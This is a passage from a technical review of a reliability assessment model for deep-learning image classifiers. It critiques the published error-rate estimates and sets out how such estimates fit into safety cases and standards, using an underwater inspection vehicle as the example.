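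Dong and colleagues attribute these results to robustness. They argue that the models for two-dimensional points are very robust, which brings the ACU below the test error, and that the RAM then finds "a middle point" that reflects the profile. Normally trained image models are less robust, so their ACU is above the test error. Dong and colleagues say MNIST's pmi is far below its ACU because its profile is very uneven. But the pmi is by definition the error rate over the profile, so robustness cannot make it lower than the error rate on a fair sample of the same inputs. Either the test sets don't follow the estimated profiles or the RAM's estimates are biased.

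The following checks are not from the papers. For the two-dimensional data, the most likely cause of the gap is the labelling of empty cells. The classifier's own vote decides the correct label in an empty cell, so errors show up there only if its predictions differ within the cell, which happens along its decision boundary. The method misses errors that cover a wider area. The cells with real labels don't correct this, because their points come from the training set, on which the Siemens model errs only 0.05% of the time. The gap is also widest for the sparse dataset, as expected if this explanation is right. Smoothing may also widen the gap, because humps a fifth as wide as the square flatten any concentration of inputs near the class boundary, and some of their probability spills over the edges.

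For MNIST, the sampled regions probably included training images, since the reported $k$ of 70,000 is the size of the whole dataset, of which 60,000 images are for training. Including them would lower the estimate, but not enough to explain the reported pmi. The training error is 0.0051, so the average error over all 70,000 images is about 0.0077, still 16 times the reported pmi.

More seriously, the image version counts the profile twice. The regions surround images from a dataset that supposedly follows the profile, so common kinds of image already supply more of the regions. Weighting each region by its density then increases their influence again. Suppose 90% of the images in use are of an easy kind with 1% errors and 10% are of a hard kind with 20% errors, and both kinds occupy equal volumes. The pmi is 0.029. A sample of 100 images would contain about 90 easy ones and 10 hard ones,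 and a plain average of their error rates would give the correct figure. Weighting each easy image by 0.9 and each hard one by 0.1 gives 0.012.

This would explain why the discrepancy is so large for MNIST, which has an uneven profile. It also fits the earlier workshop result, for which Zhao and colleagues divided the compressed space into cells, counted each cell once, and evaluated the 170,000 most probable. They reported a pmi of 0.0365 for an MNIST model with the same training and test errors. This is 77 times the later figure and much closer to the test error.

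CIFAR-10 has the opposite problem. The normally trained model's pmi is well above its test error. The CIFAR-10 profile is flatter, so double weighting matters less. But the RAM tests images that an autoencoder has rebuilt from 16 numbers, with random noise then added, and these are probably harder to classify than the original photographs. The estimate of 0.3152 is therefore relevant only if the classifier will be used on images of that quality.

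Either the reported confidence bounds or the column headed "variance" also needs correcting. For the Siemens example, the column gives 0.000004, which produces a bound of about 0.0088 under the formula, not the published 0.004899. The published figure follows only if the column holds standard deviations, and the same is true of both synthetic datasets. If so, the bounds are arithmetically right but very narrow. The Siemens bound is 0.000008 above the estimate, while the test error is 0.013 above the estimate. The bounds cover random variation in the estimates but don't account for the chance that an assumption is false.

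### Making a classifier more reliable

If an assessor finds the pmi too high, developers can try to reduce it with adversarial training, which lowered the estimated pmi on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and the underwater vehicle's simulated images. The result was different for a wheeled robot that recognises traffic signs. Its mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 for finding and labelling objects, fell from 0.988 to 0.801 on test images, and from 0.990 to 0.520 for one-way signs. Dong and colleagues warn that adversarial training may harm reliability when it reduces accuracy this much.

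Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), including Zhao but not Huang, examined the trade-off on a larger scale in *PRBench*, with 229 models and seven datasets. They found that adversarial training usually improves robustness to random noise more than methods designed for that purpose, and describe the improvement as "free". But their main measure leaves out images that the model mislabels without noise. Multiplying it by accuracy gives roughly the share of all images that the model labels correctly in noise, and the remainder is the error rate. For one CIFAR-10 model, with noise of up to 0.03 per pixel, the error rate is 7.4% after normal training and 16.5% after a common form of adversarial training. With noise of up to 0.1, the rates are 41.5% and 19.0%. Adversarial training therefore makes this model less reliable in mild noise and more reliable in heavy noise, so the choice of training method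 depends on the operational profile.

In *Probabilistic Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and Khastgir (2026) gave less weight to the most damaging altered images during training. On the harder dataset CIFAR-100, at the largest noise level they tested, one model trained this way kept 67.1% of its correct answers, compared with 59.0% after standard adversarial training. Both models were about 50% accurate on unaltered images, while a normally trained model reached 70%. Resistance to deliberate attack fell from 24.0% to 17.3%.

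None of these methods uses an operational profile. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning*, proposed one that would. They define operational adversarial examples as those with a relatively high chance of occurring in use. Finding other kinds may do little for reliability: they cite a study of conventional software in which about a third of the bugs would each take 5,000 years of normal use to appear. Their design has five steps:

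1. Learn the operational profile and build a dataset that follows it.
2. Select starting images that are both common in use and likely to cause errors.
3. Search around each one for realistic images that the model mislabels.
4. Retrain the model on them.
5. Assess it with the RAM, and repeat from step 2 until it is reliable enough.

The paper is a two-page plan without experiments. If developers keep retraining until the RAM gives an acceptable figure, they may fit the model to the RAM's errors, such as its failure to detect regions where the model is consistently wrong. A final assessment on new, independently labelled data would guard against this.

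### Using the estimate as a prior

Both RAM papers present the method as a source of the prior knowledge that conservative Bayesian inference (CBI) needs, but neither includes the calculation. CBI starts from a confidence $\theta$ that the error rate is at most $\varepsilon$, and the RAM's upper bound has this form. The Siemens example would give $\varepsilon = 0.004899$ and $\theta = 0.975$. By the CBI formula, an assessor who wants 99% confidence that the pmi is at most 0.01 would then need 182 further inputs without an error, compared with 459 under the classical calculation, which uses no prior.

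$\theta$ is the weak point, because the 97.5% holds only if all the RAM's assumptions hold. An assessor who is 80% sure of them can justify a $\theta$ of only 0.78 (0.8 × 0.975). The requirement then rises to 648 inputs, more than with no prior. Even 80% would be hard to defend in this example, since the test error is 3.7 times the supposed upper bound.

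## The safety argument: from system hazards to a permitted error rate, and its use in certification

A pmi alone does not show that a system is safe, so in the TECS article Dong and colleagues make the RAM part of a larger safety case. One part of the case starts from the claim that the whole system is acceptably safe and derives the classifier error rate the system can tolerate. The other uses the RAM's evidence to support the claim that the classifier achieves that rate.

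Their main example is a simulated underwater vehicle that surveys and inspects structures on the seabed. A neural network called YOLOv3 finds objects in the vehicle's camera images and labels each as one of six types. The vehicle then works out where the objects are and plans its path. If it gets too close to the structure it is inspecting (the "asset"), it may damage the asset or itself.

### From "acceptably safe" to a list of hazards

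"Acceptably safe" is too vague to test, so the argument starts by replacing it with "meets all its safety requirements". That step needs a side-claim that the requirements are complete and correct. If the engineers overlooked a hazard, the vehicle could meet every requirement and still be dangerous.

To find the hazards, Dong and colleagues use a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a method from the chemical industry. Qi, Conmy and colleagues (2022), in *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems*, describe how it works for the same project's vehicle. Zhao and Huang are among the co-authors. A team of experts divides the system into parts, such as the flow of data from the camera to the classifier. They combine guide words like "no" or "wrong" with what each part does, and work out what each deviation could lead to, what might cause it and what would help. These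 are some of their results for the flow of data:

| Deviation | Hazard | Cause | Possible mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No action | Erratic trajectory | Camera data stop briefly | Acoustic guidance, or keeping the maximum safe distance while uncertain |
| No action | Insufficient power | Camera data stop permanently | A monitor that checks for blank images |
| Part of action | Erratic trajectory | Corrupted camera data | A more robust camera |
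| Wrong value | Loss of communication | Hardware breakdown | A hardware monitor |

An erratic trajectory is dangerous because a vehicle that takes no action drifts with the current, possibly into an unsafe area.

Misclassification also appears as a cause, but its causes lie in the network's development, which an ordinary HAZOP doesn't examine. Qi and colleagues therefore repeat the study for the development process and for the network's internal layers. They adapt the guide words, so that "less" means too little data. The repeated study finds labelling mistakes, missing data, and security threats such as poisoned training data. One of their proposed mitigations is "classifier reliability for critical objects >X". A HAZOP can show that such a requirement is necessary, but it can't determine the value of X.

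### How safe is safe enough

X depends on how much risk the whole vehicle may pose. Dong and colleagues list four principles that regulators use to decide this:

- As low as reasonably practicable (ALARP): the operator keeps reducing the risk until further reductions would cost far more than they are worth.
- Globally at least equivalent (GALE): the new system must be at least as safe overall as existing ones, though it may be worse in some respects.
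- Substantial equivalence: the new product must be as safe as a similar one already on the market. US regulators use this for many medical devices.
- Minimum endogenous mortality (MEM): the new system must not noticeably raise the death rate of the age group least likely to die. Railway engineers usually take that rate as 2 in 10,000 a year and let a new system add at most 1 in 100,000.

In the workshop talk *Reliability Assessment For DL Classifiers & An Assurance Framework for LES*, Zhao (2021) said the trend seemed to be to compare systems with human performance. Human drivers' deaths per mile are a benchmark for self-driving cars, and doctors' success rates are a benchmark for cancer diagnosis. He considered the choice of a tolerable risk to be outside the scope of the argument and expected regulators or standards to provide it eventually.

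For the underwater vehicle, Dong and colleagues set no numerical target because they had no suitable data on human divers and operators doing the same work. GALE and substantial equivalence also need the record of something comparable, and MEM concerns deaths, but this vehicle carries nobody. An assessor can apply ALARP without a comparison, for example by asking whether a second sonar would be worth its cost, but ALARP doesn't produce a number for the classifier either.

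### From tolerable risk to a permitted error rate

Once someone has chosen a target, the engineers trace how a fault could lead to the accident. In the vehicle's case, the detector might mislabel the asset, so the planner doesn't treat it as something to avoid and sets a course too close to it. If nothing else intervenes, the vehicle fails to keep a safe distance from the asset.

Fault tree analysis (FTA) joins many such chains into one diagram, with the accident at the top and basic events, such as misclassifications and hardware failures, at the bottom. An AND gate requires all the events below it to happen, so their probabilities multiply if they are independent. An OR gate requires only one of the events below it, so small probabilities roughly add up. Engineers then try different combinations of failure rates until they find a practical one that keeps the probability of the accident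 within its limit.

Dong and colleagues published only part of the vehicle's fault tree and didn't use it to calculate probabilities, so the following example is not from their article. Suppose the tolerable risk of losing safe distance is 0.00001 per mission, and an independent backup fails to stop the vehicle 1 time in 100. The detector may then cause a dangerous approach in at most 0.00001 / 0.01, or 0.001, of missions. If the vehicle meets 50 objects per mission and any misclassification could be dangerous, the limit is about 0.001 / 50, or 0.00002, misclassifications per object.

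This limit is strict, since even the lowest pmi that Dong and colleagues reported, for handwritten digits, is about nine times as high. The limit also covers the whole camera system. If wrong positions, late detections and hardware faults can each also cause the same dangerous approach, and the engineers divide the limit equally among all four causes, misclassification is allowed only 0.000005 per object. However, the pmi also counts harmless errors, so it can overstate the risk.

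Splitting the target means much less testing. By the rule that $n$ tests without failure support a bound of about $3/n$, testing the whole vehicle against the target would take about 300,000 missions without an accident, while testing the two channels separately would take about 3,000 missions without a misclassification and 300 demands on the backup without a failure. This saving depends entirely on the side-claim that the channels fail independently.

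That side-claim may well be false, because the same conditions can defeat both channels. In general, the probability that both fail is

$$\Pr(\text{both fail}) = pq + \operatorname{cov}$$

where $p$ and $q$ are the two failure probabilities and the covariance measures how far the failures go together. Suppose all the trouble occurs in the 5% of missions with the worst water. On those missions the detector fails 2% of the time and the backup 20%. Averaged over all missions, the rates are still 0.001 and 0.01, exactly as before. But both channels fail in 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.2, or 0.0002, of missions, which is 20 times the tolerable risk. Separate tests of each channel would not reveal this. Engineers have to test the channels together in bad conditions, or show that they have no important weakness in common.

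### From objects to images

The calculation counts objects, but the pmi is a rate per image, and a moving vehicle sees each object in many images. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, works out this step for an aircraft system that warns pilots about no-entry signs at airports. His target allows the system to miss a sign in 0.0002 of taxi operations. The detector receives 12 images of the sign, and the system confirms the sign if the detector finds it in at least 6. If each image has the same independent chance $p$ of a miss, the chance of 7 or more misses is

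$$\sum_{k=7}^{12} \binom{12}{k} p^k (1-p)^{12-k}$$

This stays within the system's target of missing no more than 1 sign in 5,000 if $p$ is at most about 0.124. Pai sets the requirement at 0.1, which allows the network to miss 1 image in 10.

Pai acknowledges that successive images of a sign are not independent, but argues that engineers can still use the formula to set requirements if they check those requirements on realistic sequences. This check is essential because a network that misses every image of one sign in ten, and no others, meets the limit of 0.1 per image but misses signs 500 times as often as the target allows. Developers therefore need to test whole encounters as well as single images. Similarly, voting over several images from the underwater vehicle will correct errors caused by momentary glare, but not errors on a kind of pipeline that the network never learned to recognise.

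### From the RAM's assumptions to side-claims

The other part of the argument has to show that the classifier's pmi is below the permitted rate. Dong and colleagues turn the four steps of the RAM into a template, in which each modelling assumption becomes a side-claim. An assessor of the underwater vehicle could challenge the main ones as follows:

| RAM step | Side-claim | Possible challenge |
|---|---|---|
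| Divide the inputs into cells | All images in a cell have the same correct label | Look for murky images of two different objects that are closer together than a cell's width |
| Estimate how often each cell occurs | The data represent the mission site | Compare the simulated images with recordings from the site |
| Estimate each cell's unastuteness | The assumed label is right, and the sampled changes resemble real ones | Ask people to label some of the cells, and test with real changes in light and water |
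| Combine the cells | The sampled cells represent the rest | Compare the result with the error rate on new, labelled images from the site |

The template makes weak points easier to find, but the assumptions could still be false. An assessor would have to explain the gaps between the published image estimates and the test errors before accepting the claim.

In their safety argument templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) call such challenges "defeaters". An undercutting defeater gives a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, such as the discovery that all the images came from a simulator. A rebutting defeater gives a reason to think the claim is false, such as a sea trial with a much higher error rate. They say that how to combine the remaining doubts into one level of confidence is still a research topic.

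A cautious assessor can add up the doubts. If four side-claims each have a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%.

### What the argument leaves undeveloped

The RAM assesses only whether the classifier gives the right label. Dong and colleagues leave the claims about localisation, detection timing, tracking and security undeveloped. In his talk, Zhao called the argument complete "vertically", since it runs from the top claim to the evidence, but incomplete "horizontally". Each of the network's other functions would need its own reliability model.

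Those models would have to differ from the RAM. An estimated position always has some error, so engineers must first decide how large an error is dangerous. Timing depends on the hardware and the vehicle's speed as well as on the image. Tracking depends on a sequence of images, so its reliability can't be defined for single inputs. Security would need a worst-case measure instead of an average. Since any of these failures could bring the vehicle too close to the asset, a low pmi supports only one branch of the fault tree.

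### Dstl and the safety case templates

Dstl, part of the UK Ministry of Defence, part-funded the work and supplied three of the co-authors. Zhao and Alec Banks of Dstl also held fellowships from the Assuring Autonomy International Programme, based at the University of York. The papers carry a disclaimer that they don't represent the ministry's views or its current or future policy, so Dstl's involvement is evidence of interest but not of official approval.

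Dstl also commissioned the templates by Bloomfield and colleagues at the safety consultancy Adelard, who designed them for systems that need assurance under UK regulations, including some defence requirements. One of the colleagues, Philippa Ryan, later worked on the HAZOP study. The template for a sensor with machine learning has separate branches for evidence from trials and evidence from development, much like the 2020 SafeComp framework. Other templates cover requirements, hazard analysis, safety monitors and later changes to the system. Together they give an assessor a much wider set of arguments than the TECS article, though the article goes further in calculating one number.

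### Standards and certification

Some existing standards already use pfd. For example, IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, grades rarely used protective functions by their average pfd. The lowest grade allows between 1 failure in 10 demands and 1 in 100, and the highest between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. But the standard applies these calculations to random hardware failures and relies on prescribed development methods to control software faults, so a neural network's pfd is not necessarily acceptable evidence under IEC 61508, even though it has the right form.

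Aviation makes a similar distinction. As Pai explains, aircraft engineers assign failure probabilities to hardware, while for software they require a more rigorous development process when a failure would have more serious effects. He expects regulators will require numerical targets for machine learning components too. European guidance from 2024 proposes linking such targets to a model's performance, but doesn't explain how to derive one from the other. As of 2025, the industry committees writing the new aviation standards had not published them.

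In 2022 Dong and colleagues wrote that existing standards could not be applied to systems that use machine learning. This is no longer true of road vehicles. ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), covers safety-related AI in mass-produced vehicles other than mopeds. It describes properties of AI systems that manufacturers can use to argue that there is no unreasonable risk, and includes material on metrics and thresholds. A manufacturer could present a pmi and a permitted limit in such an argument, but would still have to justify the RAM, because the document does not cover particular methods such as deep neural networks in detail. ISO has listed the document as "to be revised" since February 2026.

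ISO/PAS 8800 builds on two older standards, which Salako and Muhammad summarise. ISO 26262 deals with hazards from malfunctioning electronics, and grades them by how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well the driver could control it. ISO 21448 deals with harm from a system that has no fault but isn't capable enough. A misclassification usually falls under ISO 21448, because the network is running as its developers built it. UL 4600 gives assessors a structure for examining the evidence in an autonomous system's safety case, and the layout of side-claims in the TECS article suits this well. None of these road vehicle standards would directly cover the underwater vehicle.

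The closest academic counterpart is Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS), a method from York. In *Safety assurance of Machine Learning for autonomous systems*, Paterson, Hawkins, Picardi and colleagues (2025) describe how developers build the safety case alongside the network, gathering evidence at each stage from requirements and data to testing and deployment. They report applications in healthcare, cars and aerospace, and say the method has supported policy and industry guidance for defence, healthcare and cars. AMLAS covers far more of the development process than the RAM, which could supply one piece of evidence for AMLAS's testing stage.

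Hu, Di Sandro and colleagues (2025), in *Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components*, think AMLAS pays too little attention to changes in the operating environment, such as frost or dimmer light. Their extension, AMLAS-r, requires an argument that such changes leave the component's performance "reasonably unaffected". This is a different idea of reliability from the pmi. A classifier that does badly in murky water can still have a low pmi at a site where the water is nearly always clear, but the weakness would show up in an argument about changing conditions. That argument would not establish how often the vehicle will meet murky water, so an assessor who needs a failure rate for a fault tree still needs the operational profile.

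No standard, regulator or certified product is known to use the RAM, and its visible influence is in research. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) and Pai both cite the TECS article, and Pai uses an equivalent definition of failure probability. Pai calls the RAM "bottom-up" because it starts from a trained component and its data, whereas his own method starts from the safety target for the aircraft. The description fits the RAM, but the TECS argument also includes a top-down part. Pai adds a complete numerical example of that part. Dong and colleagues could not give one for the underwater vehicle because they had no safety target for it.
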